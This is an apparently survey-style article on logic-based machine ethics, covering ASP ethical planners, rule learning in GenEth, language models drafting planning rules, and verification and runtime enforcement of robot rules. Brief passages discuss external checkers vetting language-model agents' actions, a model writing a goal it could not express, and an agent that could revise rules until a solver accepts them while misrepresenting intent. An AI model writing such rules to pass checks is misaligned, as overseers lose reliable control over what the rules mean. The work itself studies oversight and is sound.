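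Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that logic-based agents are explainable almost by design, because logical proofs translate easily into ordinary language. This applies more to a proof in LogiKEy than to an optimal plan in ASP. An ASP system can trace why a rule applied, but it selects a plan because no other plan has a lower penalty, and there may be no short proof of that.

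### Checking another planner's actions

Agents built on language models now do most automated planning of open-ended tasks, where nobody can list every action and effect in advance. Logic can still be used to check these agents. In the architecture that Benzmüller and colleagues describe, a separate ethical reasoner assesses each critical action before the system carries it out. The reasoner can assess actions proposed by either a logic program or a neural network.

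Costantini proposes checks that run while an agent works. A sequence of past events triggers a check of whether some condition holds over a period of time, and a violation can trigger a repair. For an office agent in a hospital, a simple rule might be:

```
:- sends(M, outside), contains(M, patient_record).
```

The logic is easy, but something has to translate each email into facts such as `contains(M, patient_record)`. If the agent paraphrases the record and the translation misses it, the fact is absent and the rule allows the email. Requiring proof that every email is harmless would prevent this but might block most of the agent's work.

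A checker can also leave an agent stuck. In one of Dargasz's tests, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent that had learned its route without the ban on pushing kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered none of its 1,000 packages. When it trained with the ban, it took the other bridge and delivered them all. A language-model agent might similarly need to know why an action was refused to look for a permitted alternative instead of repeating the attempt.

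This evidence is indirect. Dargasz's agent moves on a small grid, Benzmüller and colleagues' case studies test the reasoner without a planner, and Costantini's checks are designed for agents written in logic. None of this work measures how reliably rules restrain a language model. In Zhong and colleagues' prototype, a language model drafts the rules instead of being restrained by them, and an ordinary planner follows them.

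### The approaches side by side

| Criterion | ASP | Higher-order logic (LogiKEy) | Several theories under uncertainty | Ranked reasons with learning | Fuzzy norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions and conflicts | Short rules, with levels or weights | Depends on the logic chosen | Ranks whole theories | Ranks default rules | Fixed order of conditions |
| Duties over time | Needs time steps and a length limit | Temporal logics, some beyond the model finders | Fixed number of steps | Networks learn to carry them out | Not covered |
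| Uncertainty | Needs a probabilistic extension | Needs a suitable logic | Built in | Learned, but the ranking ignores it | Degrees, not probabilities |
| Beliefs and intentions | Awkward | Strong | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Incomparable values | With asprin | Depends on the logic chosen | Equal ranks, but objections add up | Rules can stay unranked | Not covered |
| Explanation | Rules applied and penalties | Proofs and counterexamples | Objections to each strategy | Shows the duty, not why the network chose a move | Scores and cut-offs |
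| Running cost | Grounding and search | May never finish | Exponential in the worst case | Retraining when the world changes | Simple arithmetic |
| Maturity | Established solvers, prototype ethical planners | Established provers, library of logics | Tested on one dilemma | Tested on small bridge worlds | One worked case |

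## Do the written rules say what people meant?

The medicine robot's closure rule forbids the action `go(corridor)`. If the corridor closes while the robot is already inside, the robot can wait there for an hour without breaking the rule. Whoever closed the corridor to contain an infection would object, but the program doesn't include their reason for closing it, so a solver can apply the rule correctly and still produce this plan.

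How closely the written rules match what people meant depends partly on where the rules come from. Experts can write them by hand, a learning program can generalise them from cases people have judged, or a language model can draft them.

### Rules written by experts

Writing rules by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder formalises only four or five pages of law a day. Experts also write different rules for the same text, which is a deeper problem. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, and only 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a list of terms, 26% to 53% matched.

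Some of these differences are stylistic, since one coder may write three rules where another writes one. Others reflect different readings of the law. Horner and colleagues point out that every formalisation is an interpretation. Only a court can settle which interpretation is authentic, and courts do so only for provisions in dispute. A planner that uses one expert's rules therefore follows that expert's reading. Running several experts' versions on the same cases would show which differences change a verdict.

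### Rules learned from judged cases

People may agree about a case without being able to state the rule behind their verdict. *Inductive logic programming* searches for general rules that fit a set of judged examples. Anderson and Anderson (2014) use it in *GenEth* to learn how to balance *prima facie duties*, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that bind us unless a weightier duty conflicts with them.

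In one of their domains, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each option on several duties and states which option is better. In the first two cases, the scores are for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy:

| Case | Better option | Worse option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control (1, −1, 1) | Take control (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 2) |
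| The driver drifts in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead | Take control (1, 1, −1) | Leave the driver in control (1, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) |

The program also stores each case in reverse, with the signs swapped, as an example that the rule must reject. It starts with a rule that accepts everything and sets minimum differences until the rule rejects all the reversed cases. If this also excludes an original case, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it.

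For the lane change alone, it is enough to require a difference of at least −1 on autonomy. This accepts (0, 0, 2) and rejects (0, 0, −2). But it gets the drifting driver wrong, because it rejects (0, 2, −2) and accepts the reverse. With both cases, the program learns that one option is preferable to another if

- the difference is at least −1 on staying in lane and at least −1 on autonomy, or
- the difference is at least 1 on staying in lane.

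For these scores, the action with better lane-keeping is preferred, and autonomy is used only to break ties. If two cases later have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist for another duty or a finer scale to distinguish them.

After six cases, the rule has five alternatives. One accepts any option that is better at staying in lane, and another accepts any option that is better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver crosses the line to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back towards the person. The rule ranks each option above the other, because leaving the driver in control prevents harm and taking control keeps the car in its lane. At best, this treats staying in lane as equal to saving a life. None of the six cases set these two duties against each other, so the program had no example from which to learn their ranking. Anderson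 and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases don't cover every interaction between duties, and one more judged case could correct this error.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, learn ASP rules in a similar way for a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters possible replies, facts about them and a verdict on each:

| Reply | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
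| The product is a healthy way to lose weight | No evidence supports it | Unethical |
| A claim about another product | Evidence supports it | Not unethical |
| Without our product you will become fat | It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical |
| A claim about a further product | It exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical |

After the first reply, the program's rule is that every answer is unethical. The second reply makes it add a condition about evidence. After the fourth, it has two rules, shown here with simplified names:

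```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), no_evidence(V).
unethical(V) :- answer(V), false_belief(V).
```

These cases would fit a narrower second rule equally well, under which a reply that spreads a false belief is wrong only if it also exploits emotions. To tell the two versions apart, the trainer would have to judge a reply that spreads a false belief without exploiting emotions. Because the rules are readable, the trainer can notice the ambiguity and add such a case.

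The condition about evidence also needs care, because `no_evidence(V)` is a recorded fact. If a programmer replaced it with `not evidence(V)`, the rule would label the fourth reply unethical, because the trainer recorded nothing about evidence for it either way. Dyoub and colleagues ran the learner on a small set of examples and left a test in real chats to future work.

### Rules drafted by language models

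A language model can propose rules without any cases that people have already judged. Zhong and colleagues described a prototype that does this, Principles2Plan, in December 2025. The user uploads the planning problem in PDDL, describes the initial state and any assumptions, names principles such as privacy or beneficence, and chooses a language model. The model drafts rules and gives a reason for each one. After the user edits and rates the rules, the model translates them into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for ethical rules, and the user checks this code beside the English version. The planner then produces one plan with the rules and one without them.

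The user can catch a mistake at several points, but checking the code requires some knowledge of PDDL. Zhong and colleagues recognise that many of the intended users, such as experts in elderly care, probably lack it. Comparing the two plans is easier, but only shows what the rules do in one problem.

Zhong and colleagues report no user study of the prototype. They evaluated the underlying method with one open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. According to the research group's web page, *Machine Ethics*, the test covered nine scenarios in three domains. The generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 on Sentence-BERT, a measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". Neither figure shows that the rules express what a user meant. "Share the record with the family" and "do not share the record with the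 family" are close by many measures of similarity but require opposite actions.

Other studies measure translation more directly. In early 2025, some models still made elementary mistakes in PDDL. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found that several models wrote `(action` where the language requires `(:action`. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six stronger models from 2025 on 90 planning goals, half of them from domains based on video games. The models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and only one reply in the whole test had invalid syntax.

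Half of the goals were impossible to express with the facts and objects available, and the right response was to explain the problem. Across all six models, the models wrote a goal anyway in 18 cases and refused a goal they could have expressed in 9. Writing a goal anyway is the more worrying mistake for an ethical planner. If a user asks a care robot not to embarrass a patient and the domain has no fluent for embarrassment, a model might write a rule about closing the curtains. The code would run, and the user might not notice that it covers much less than the request.

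*ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) tested a language-model agent on writing ASP programs for 128 problems stated in English, mostly puzzles, scheduling and optimisation. The agent could run a solver, read the error messages and test parts of its program before submitting it. It solved every problem in every run. The best earlier accuracy, on an older set of problems, was 58.5%, but that test rejected many correct programs because their wording differed from the reference.

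This makes writing valid ASP a minor obstacle when a problem is clearly specified. Each of Szeider's problems has a precise description and a program that checks the solution. "Treat patients with respect" has neither, so an agent could revise its rules until the solver accepts them, and the rules could still misrepresent what respect means. Rules about what happens over the course of a plan may also be harder to translate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation from English into linear temporal logic became less successful as the formulas and descriptions grew longer.

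Horner and colleagues come closest to testing real norms. They had models translate sections on complaints from an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. The models always identified correctly whether something was an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, but were less accurate on conditions. The best system, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched the meaning of one of the experts' 52 rules. Some of the mismatches were not errors, because the models sometimes formalised parts of the code that the experts had left out. A perfect match is also an unreasonable standard, given how rarely the human coders agreed on the Copyright Act.

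One of their examples shows how a translation can be wrong even if each of its rules is correct. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain other clauses. A translation listed the four permissions but left out the ban on closing complaints otherwise. A planner using that translation could close every complaint at once without breaking a rule.

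All these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so accuracy has probably improved, but even a better model can't recover an intention the user never expressed.

### Faults that a program can find

Some faults are visible in the rules themselves. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, checks policies written in AOPL, the language for permissions and obligations. Two rules about military officers are enough to illustrate the main faults:

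```
r1: ¬permitted(command(C, M)) if authorised(C, M)
r2: permitted(command(C, M))  if colonel(C)
```

Here C is an officer and M is a mission. Officers may not command missions that they authorised, but colonels may command.

| Fault | Policy | State that reveals it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | r1 and r2, both strict | A colonel authorised the mission | Commanding is both permitted and not permitted |
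| Ambiguous | r1 and r2, both with "normally" and no preference between them | The same | One answer set permits it and another doesn't |
| Underspecified | Either version | A captain did not authorise the mission | No rule applies |
| Obligation to do something not permitted | r1 and "an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it" | An officer authorised the mission and a superior orders them to command it | Obeying either rule breaks the other |

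To find these faults, Inclezan turns each policy rule into data. Facts list its label, conditions and conclusion, along with the English sentence it came from. An ASP program works out which rules apply in a given state and looks for clashes. In simplified form, the test for inconsistency is:

```
clash(A, S1, S2) :- applies(R1), head(R1, permitted(A)),      text(R1, S1),
                    applies(R2), head(R2, neg(permitted(A))), text(R2, S2).
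```

The policy's author then sees the two English sentences that conflict. The right repair depends on what the author meant. Gelfond and Lobo, who designed AOPL, assumed that both rules about officers had exceptions and that the colonel's permission should take precedence. Inclezan objects to leaving such decisions to a programmer, who may know less about the domain than the policy's author.

Leaving an action underspecified may be harmless, but it can also indicate an oversight. A planner that prefers explicitly permitted actions might never choose one that the policy's author forgot to mention. The method examines one action in one state at a time, so someone has to supply the states or search through them. As of 2023, a tool for policy authors was still planned.

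The checks cannot detect a rule that is clear and consistent but wrong. If the author reversed the preference between the two rules about officers, the policy would still pass. In the example, the English sentence for r2 is "A colonel is allowed to command a mission they authorized", but r2 has no condition about authorisation, so it permits colonels to command any mission. The checks don't report this subtler mismatch because none of them compares a rule with its English sentence.

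### What agreement with ethicists shows

Test cases can reveal rules that are consistent but wrong. Dilemmas and deontic paradoxes are convenient test cases because they are short and many have a widely accepted answer. But a program can pass the standard version and fail a close variant. Hatschka's fence program, for example, handled a cottage with a fence correctly but not a cottage without one. It is therefore useful to supplement the famous cases with variants that change one fact at a time.

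Anderson and Anderson compare a program's verdicts with those of ethicists in what they call an *Ethical Turing Test*. They gave five ethicists 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the program, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

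Two features of the test make 88% look better than it is. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, so they tested whether other ethicists shared the trainers' judgement. Only the remaining 40% tested whether the rules carried over to new cases.

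The test also missed the conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm. Six of the eight driving questions were the training cases, and the other two were about mild speeding and a bale of hay. A panel can only reveal mistakes in the cases it is asked about. A solver could search the possible scores for pairs of options where the rule ranks each above the other, and the ethicists could then judge those pairs.

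Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions as the standard. They argue that an intuition isn't an argument, and that morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions. They also doubt that professional ethicists' intuitions are better than anyone else's, but concede that their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite studied whether ethicists act on their beliefs. Finally, they argue that intuitions give no guidance where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson would keep machines out of such decisions, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, and that not choosing is also a choice.

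Their objection matters less when the test is whether a rule expresses what a panel meant, because the panel's verdicts are then the right standard, even if its intuitions are unreliable. Agreement between the program and the panel doesn't show that the rule is right, since both could be wrong.

Hooker and Kim also criticise how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company gets an innocent manager sent to prison to please 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. This is a strong objection to adding up scores, but it has less force against the rules GenEth learns, which compare each duty with its own minimum and never add duties together. A minimum for autonomy could therefore protect the manager however many shareholders there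 were, provided someone had supplied a case that taught the program to require it.

Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from a consistency test, which requires that the reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting, on the grounds that being on time is important, fails the test because the city would crack down if every driver did this. The driver would pass with the narrower reason of being late for an appointment with the boss, since few drivers would ever be in that position. Hooker and Kim rule out the narrower reason by requiring the most general reason that is true of the agent. Someone still has to decide which reason that is, so their method also depends on human judgement.

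### What explanations reveal

An explanation can lead a user to a wrong rule even when nobody planned a test for it. In ASP, a *justification* traces an atom back through the rules and facts that support it. Suppose a hospital wants to let the medicine robot through a closed corridor in an emergency, so a programmer writes:

```
forbidden(go(R)) :- closed(R), not alarm.
```

During an emergency, the robot goes through the lobby and a nurse asks why. The justification for `forbidden(go(corridor))` is that `closed(corridor)` is a fact and no rule derives `alarm`. The programmer can then see that the hospital's system records emergencies as `ward_alarm`, so the exception never applied. The programmer could not have discovered this from the plan alone, because the robot normally goes through the lobby.

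Jedwabny and colleagues chose ASP for ethical planning partly because explanation methods for it already exist, including ones that explain why an atom is missing from every answer set. Their short paper mentions these methods but doesn't use them to produce any explanations.

A partial explanation of why a plan is impermissible can mislead the user. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, consider a plan with two bad actions, a₂ and a₃, either of which is enough to make the plan impermissible under a deontological principle. If the explanation includes only a₂, the user may remove it and expect the plan to be permissible. The system therefore also computes what the user would have to change, which here is both actions.

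Their system can also answer questions of the form "why A rather than B?" It adds B to the planning problem as a constraint, finds a new plan and explains the verdict on each plan. If no plan with B satisfies the principle, the system drops the principle, plans again and explains how the new plan violates it.

In an online study, Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people infer a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding those who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30. Each participant read one explanation of the robot's verdict on the lever version of the trolley problem. The explanation was based on a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle and covered either pulling the lever alone or both pulling it and refraining, which made six groups of 37 to 44 people. Participants then rated how likely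 the robot was to reach each of four verdicts on the footbridge case: that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

The content of the explanation clearly affected people's predictions. Those who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than the other groups did, and less likely to approve of refraining. They must have used the reasons and not just the verdict on the lever, because pulling it was permissible in both the deontological and the utilitarian explanations. Explaining both options seemed to help slightly more than explaining one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

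The study covers only simple principles and one pair of stock dilemmas, as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge. It also tests whether people can infer a principle, which is easier than noticing that a rule is wrong. The deontological explanation described pulling a lever as "not inherently bad", and participants had to supply the premise that pushing someone off a bridge is bad. In the program, that premise depends on a number a programmer assigns to the action. If the programmer had forgotten to make the number negative, the robot would permit the push, but participants would have read the same explanation of the lever and probably made the same prediction.

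## Does the program do what its rules say?

In the medical dilemma, the doctrine of double effect rules out the treatment called Alpha because it kills 20 patients and cures only 15. Yet the program that Berreby and colleagues printed in 2017 would permit Alpha. These are the lines responsible:

```
imp(benCosts, A) :- weightAct(A, N), number(N), N < 0.
imp(dde3, A)     :- imp(benefitsCosts, A).
```

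Another rule permits an action under double effect, written `per(dde, A)`, unless the program derives one of three objections: `dde1` (the action is bad in itself), `dde2` (a bad effect leads to a good one) or `dde3`.

The top rule records its result under `benCosts`, but the double-effect rule checks for `benefitsCosts`. No rule derives `imp(benefitsCosts, A)` for any action, so the proportionality condition never applies. Alpha isn't bad in itself and the deaths it causes don't lead to any cures, so no other condition rules it out either.

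The table of verdicts in the same paper lists Alpha as barred, so the program that produced the table probably used the right name. Berreby and colleagues released their full source code separately, and the mistake may exist only in the printed text. The French journal version shortens the verdict's name to `benC`, but its double-effect rule still uses `benefitsCosts`.

The listing in the journal version has two more mismatches of this kind. It declares a value called `respectTDead`, but transplants offend against `respectDead`, so as printed the value has no effect on Gamma. It also defines the weight of a group as `t_weight`, with two arguments, but the scoring rules use `t_Weight`, with three. ASP treats these as different predicates, so in the program as printed every treatment would have a weight of 0, and the test of benefits against costs would permit all of them.

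### Why a misspelling becomes a permission

All these slips make the program more permissive, because it permits whatever it cannot prove impermissible. In ASP, a misspelt condition causes no error but never holds, so the prohibition that depends on it never applies.

The programmer can reverse the default and make permission depend on passing each test:

```
passes(benCosts, A) :- weightAct(A, N), N >= 0.
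per(dde, A) :- act(A), passes(self, A), passes(means, A),
               passes(benCosts, A).
```

If the last line misspelt `benCosts`, the program would permit no treatment, and the programmer would notice on the first run. This version also rejects any treatment that has no recorded weight. But the test on means still needs default negation, because an action passes only if it has *no* bad effect that leads to a good one, and a misspelling there could again make the program permit too much.

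Software can also search for conditions that nothing satisfies. Clingo prints a notice when an atom in the body of a rule doesn't match the head of any rule. To catch the mistake in the double-effect rule, a tool would have to compare the arguments of predicates as well as their names, because other rules do derive `imp`.

Such notices can also be false alarms. In the three-rule program about the shortcut, for example, no rule derives `closed`, by design. The programmer can add the line `#defined closed/0.` to suppress the notice.

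### Faults in a network of rules

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation…*, use the term *dangling antecedent* for a condition that nothing satisfies. They look for such faults by turning the rules into a *Petri net*, a graph with circles for statements and bars for rules. A token on a circle means the statement holds. When every circle leading into a bar has a token, the bar fires and puts a token on each circle it leads to.

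By following every possible firing, a program can list what the rules can ever derive. This reveals missing rules, contradictions, loops and redundant rules.

Dyoub and Lisi's example is a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now, depending on the risk of physical harm. It uses fuzzy logic to estimate that risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state. Splitting each of the six rules into its simplest parts gives twelve rules, and Dyoub and Lisi found no structural faults in them.

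They then compared the rules with a reference model that they had discussed with experts in the field. The model includes the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the robot's rules had left out, so they added these to the rules. The structural check could not have found this omission, because the original rules already fitted together.

The reference model also includes two expected results. Each rule has a certainty factor, and its conclusion is true to the degree of its least true condition multiplied by that factor. If "severe illness" is true to degree 0.9 and "bad mental state" to degree 0.8, "high risk" should be true to a degree above 0.7. The high-risk rule has a factor of 0.9, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the model meets this expectation.

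In the other case, the illness is moderate, the mental state is good and the long-term consequences are moderate. "Try again later" is expected to be true to a degree above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and conclude that the model still contains errors. Their calculation leaves out the last rule's factor of 0.8, which would lower the result to about 0.51. Both rules on this path have a factor of 0.8, so the result cannot exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if every input is completely true. Either the factors or the expected result must therefore change.

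At the time of the paper, Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that estimates risk, and they were still looking for tools to automate the checks.

### Testing an ASP program

A programmer can test a few rules separately by giving them invented facts in place of the rest of the program. A hard constraint then states the expected result, so that a wrong result leaves the solver with no answer set. Here is a test for the rules printed in 2017:

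```
% invented facts
act(alpha).  number(-5).  weightAct(alpha, -5).

% expected result
:- per(dde, alpha).
```

The printed rules derive `per(dde, alpha)`, so the test fails. With the right name in the double-effect rule, the program has one answer set and the test passes.

The fault shows up only in some cases. The 2017 paper gives six verdicts for double effect, on three treatments under two accounts of the Good, and only one of them reveals it. Under the right to life, Alpha has a weight of 60 and passes the test of proportion anyway. Beta passes under both accounts, and Gamma fails under both because its deaths lead to cures. The trolley problem in the journal version wouldn't reveal the fault either, because pushing the person is impermissible on other grounds and diverting the trolley does more good than harm.

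The solver can find the revealing case itself. The journal version states that double effect is stricter than the test of benefits against costs, so any action that passes the first must pass the second. This program looks for an exception:

```
act(a).   number(-1..1).
1 { weightAct(a, N) : number(N) } 1.
{ imp(dde1, a) }.   { imp(dde2, a) }.

:- not per(dde, a).
:- not imp(benCosts, a).
```

The solver can give the action a weight of −1, 0 or 1 and mark it as passing or failing each of the other two conditions, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The two constraints keep only those in which double effect permits an action that does more harm than good. The printed rules leave one such combination, in which the weight is −1 and the action passes both other conditions, while the corrected rule leaves none.

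Testing a planner takes more care because it usually has many answer sets. To test that no plan uses the closed corridor, a programmer can add a constraint that removes every plan that doesn't use it, then check that no answer set remains. But this test also passes if a mistake elsewhere has removed every plan, so the programmer also needs to test that some plan exists without that constraint.

With weak constraints, a test can also change which plan is best. Suppose the closure is a weak constraint and the test keeps only plans that use the corridor. The solver will return the best corridor plan, even though the robot would normally take the lobby. The programmer must first run the program without the test to find the lowest penalty, then look for a corridor plan with that penalty.

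### Proof for every input

The search for an exception covered only twelve cases, so we need a proof to cover every action and every weight. *Verifying Tight Logic Programs with anthem and Vampire* (Fandinno, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2020) describes anthem, a tool that translates an ASP program into formulas of classical logic. The theorem prover Vampire then tries to derive the programmer's claims from those formulas.

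Here is the double-effect test as a small program, with a separate predicate for each verdict:

```
too_costly(A) :- weight(A, N), N < 0.
ruled_out(A)  :- self_bad(A).
ruled_out(A)  :- bad_means(A).
ruled_out(A)  :- too_costly(A).
permitted(A)  :- act(A), not ruled_out(A).
```

The translation collects all the rules for a predicate and turns "if" into "if and only if":

- too_costly(A) ↔ ∃N (weight(A, N) ∧ N < 0)
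- ruled_out(A) ↔ self_bad(A) ∨ bad_means(A) ∨ too_costly(A)
- permitted(A) ↔ act(A) ∧ ¬ruled_out(A)

Suppose we want to prove that no permitted action is too costly: ∀A (permitted(A) → ¬too_costly(A)). If A is permitted, it isn't ruled out, and so it isn't too costly. This holds for any number of actions with any weights. If a condition in the fourth rule were misspelt, `too_costly` would disappear from the second formula and the proof would fail.

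A slightly stronger claim fails even for the correct program. Suppose we claim that every permitted action has a weight of at least 0:

∀A (permitted(A) → ∃N (weight(A, N) ∧ N ≥ 0)).

An action with no recorded weight is a counterexample, because nothing rules it out. The proof succeeds once we assume that every action has a weight, so the guarantee depends on whoever enters the data.

The translation is exact only for some programs. The rules `a :- b.` and `b :- a.` have one stable model, in which neither atom is true, but the formula a ↔ b also allows both to be true. The 2020 paper therefore requires programs to be *tight*, which means that no predicate depends on itself through conditions without `not`. The rules Berreby and colleagues printed break this requirement because one verdict of `imp` depends on another, so the small program splits the verdicts up.

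A planner's persistence rule also violates this requirement, since `holds` at one time depends on `holds` at the time before. *Locally Tight Programs* (Fandinno, Lifschitz and Temple, 2024) relaxes the requirement to allow such rules, provided that no chain of dependencies leads back to the same atom or goes on forever. If the prover finds no proof, the claim may still be true, since some proofs are too hard to find in the time available.

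### Checking every run of an agent

A robot also has to respond to events while it works, and these can happen in many orders. A *model checker* takes a description of an agent and its surroundings, follows every possible sequence of events and tests whether a temporal formula holds in all of them. If the formula fails, the checker returns a sequence that violates it.

Suppose the corridor can close at any moment, and the medicine robot must leave at the next step if it is inside:

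G((closed ∧ inside) → X ¬inside)

If the program forbids only entering a closed corridor, the checker will find a sequence in which the robot enters, the corridor closes and the robot waits there.

Dyoub and Lisi report that most work on implementing machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all. One exception they describe is a 2015 paper by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield on a *consequence engine*. This is a separate part of a robot's software that simulates the available actions, predicts their outcomes and selects the most ethical action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wrote the engine as an agent program and checked it with AJPF, a model checker for such programs. The case they checked came from earlier experiments in which one robot had to keep another, standing in for a person, from falling into a hole.

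*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies the approach to an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. When its ordinary plans don't fit the situation, the agent compares the alternatives under an ethical policy that ranks the principles a plan might break. The paper checks that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. This property still holds if the agent wrongly believes that a field is empty and lands the aircraft there.

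Rules may also differ from one setting to another. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021), each part of the ethical model that applies only in some settings has a *guard*, a formula that is true in those settings. The agent updates its rules when a guard becomes true or false. A model checker can then test whether the values that matter everywhere hold in every setting. For the medicine robot, it could check that switching from day rules to night rules never permits the robot to enter an infected ward.

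Model checking covers the order of events, but the number of possible states doubles with each true-or-false condition added. Twenty conditions already allow 2²⁰, or about a million, states. The environment in a check is therefore usually much simpler than a real one.

### Enforcing rules while the robot works

Software can also apply ethical rules from outside the robot's main program and correct its behaviour as it works. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a system of this kind called SLEEC@run.time. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their example is a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules says:

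- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask the patient what to do next,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. In ASP, the rule would look like this:

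```
show_next :- idle, not fewer_reps.
encourage :- idle, fewer_reps, not encouraged.
ask       :- idle, fewer_reps, encouraged, not hurt.
alert     :- idle, fewer_reps, encouraged, hurt.
```

If a patient is hurt but has finished every repetition, the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they acknowledge that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems. The mealtime rule has the same structure. Its exception for patients at risk of low blood sugar alerts the nurse only if the patient is also in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder to eat.

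The system applies the rules in a loop:

1. A *monitor* turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, 26°C or more counts as too warm.
2. An *enforcer* passes the conditions to a server that runs the rules and returns the robot's obligations.
3. An *executor* turns each obligation into tasks.
4. The robot carries out these tasks in place of what it had planned.

The rules run as an *abstract state machine*, a formal model that updates its state step by step. Before using the rules, the designers can simulate them on random inputs and test that certain obligations, such as opening and closing the same door, never occur together. They can also search for rules that never fire, the kind of fault in the printed double-effect program. An administrator can replace the rules without changing or stopping the robot's own software.

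### How well the enforcement worked

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics about the rules, revising them between interviews. One suggested a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The academics disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or only meets a legal requirement. All four had published on SLEEC rules and worked in fields related to computer science, so nurses and patients might have raised different problems, such as the treatment of low blood sugar.

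To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out the expected obligations from the rules. The system produced the expected result every time. This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but the test can't reveal a mistake in the rules themselves, because the expected results came from those rules.

Under the printed rule for starting a training session, if a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to leave the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it should do nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot asks only if it has already asked. The condition is probably a misprint for "unless permission was already asked". If the program had the same mistake, a test based on the printed rule would still pass.

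On average, an obligation reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Running the rules took an average of 1.68 milliseconds, and the rest of the delay came from messages between programs and other processing. This is fast enough for deciding whether to encourage a patient, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 2 metres in 76 milliseconds.

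De Sanctis and colleagues also generated 110 artificial sets of rules, the largest with 60 rules and 1,200 clauses, where a clause is a basic rule or one of its exceptions. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses took about four times as long. The largest published set they considered has 39 rules for a car, and artificial sets of about that size took an average of 15 milliseconds to run.

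In these experiments, a test program supplied the conditions and recorded the robot's responses, so the robot didn't have to recognise anything. The exercise rule was also tested on a real humanoid robot called ARI, which carried out the right obligations. That prototype didn't yet support time limits, so it couldn't enforce the rule's one-minute rest.

The enforcement system doesn't replace a planner, because it responds to conditions only once they arise, while a planner can avoid them. If the corridor closes while the medicine robot is inside, an enforcement rule can require the robot to leave. Only a planner with advance information about the closure can choose the lobby from the start.

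### What the checks take for granted

A proof about a program holds only in the world the program describes. In the medicine robot's program, nothing makes `loaded` false, so once the robot has loaded the medicine, it can never lose it. We could prove that every plan ends with the medicine at the ward, yet a real robot could drop it on the way. The program omits this possible effect of driving, and a model checker using the same description would miss it too.

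The description can also get the starting situation wrong. If a map marks a locked door as open, every plan through that door may satisfy the rules and still fail. Running more tests with the same map won't reveal the error.

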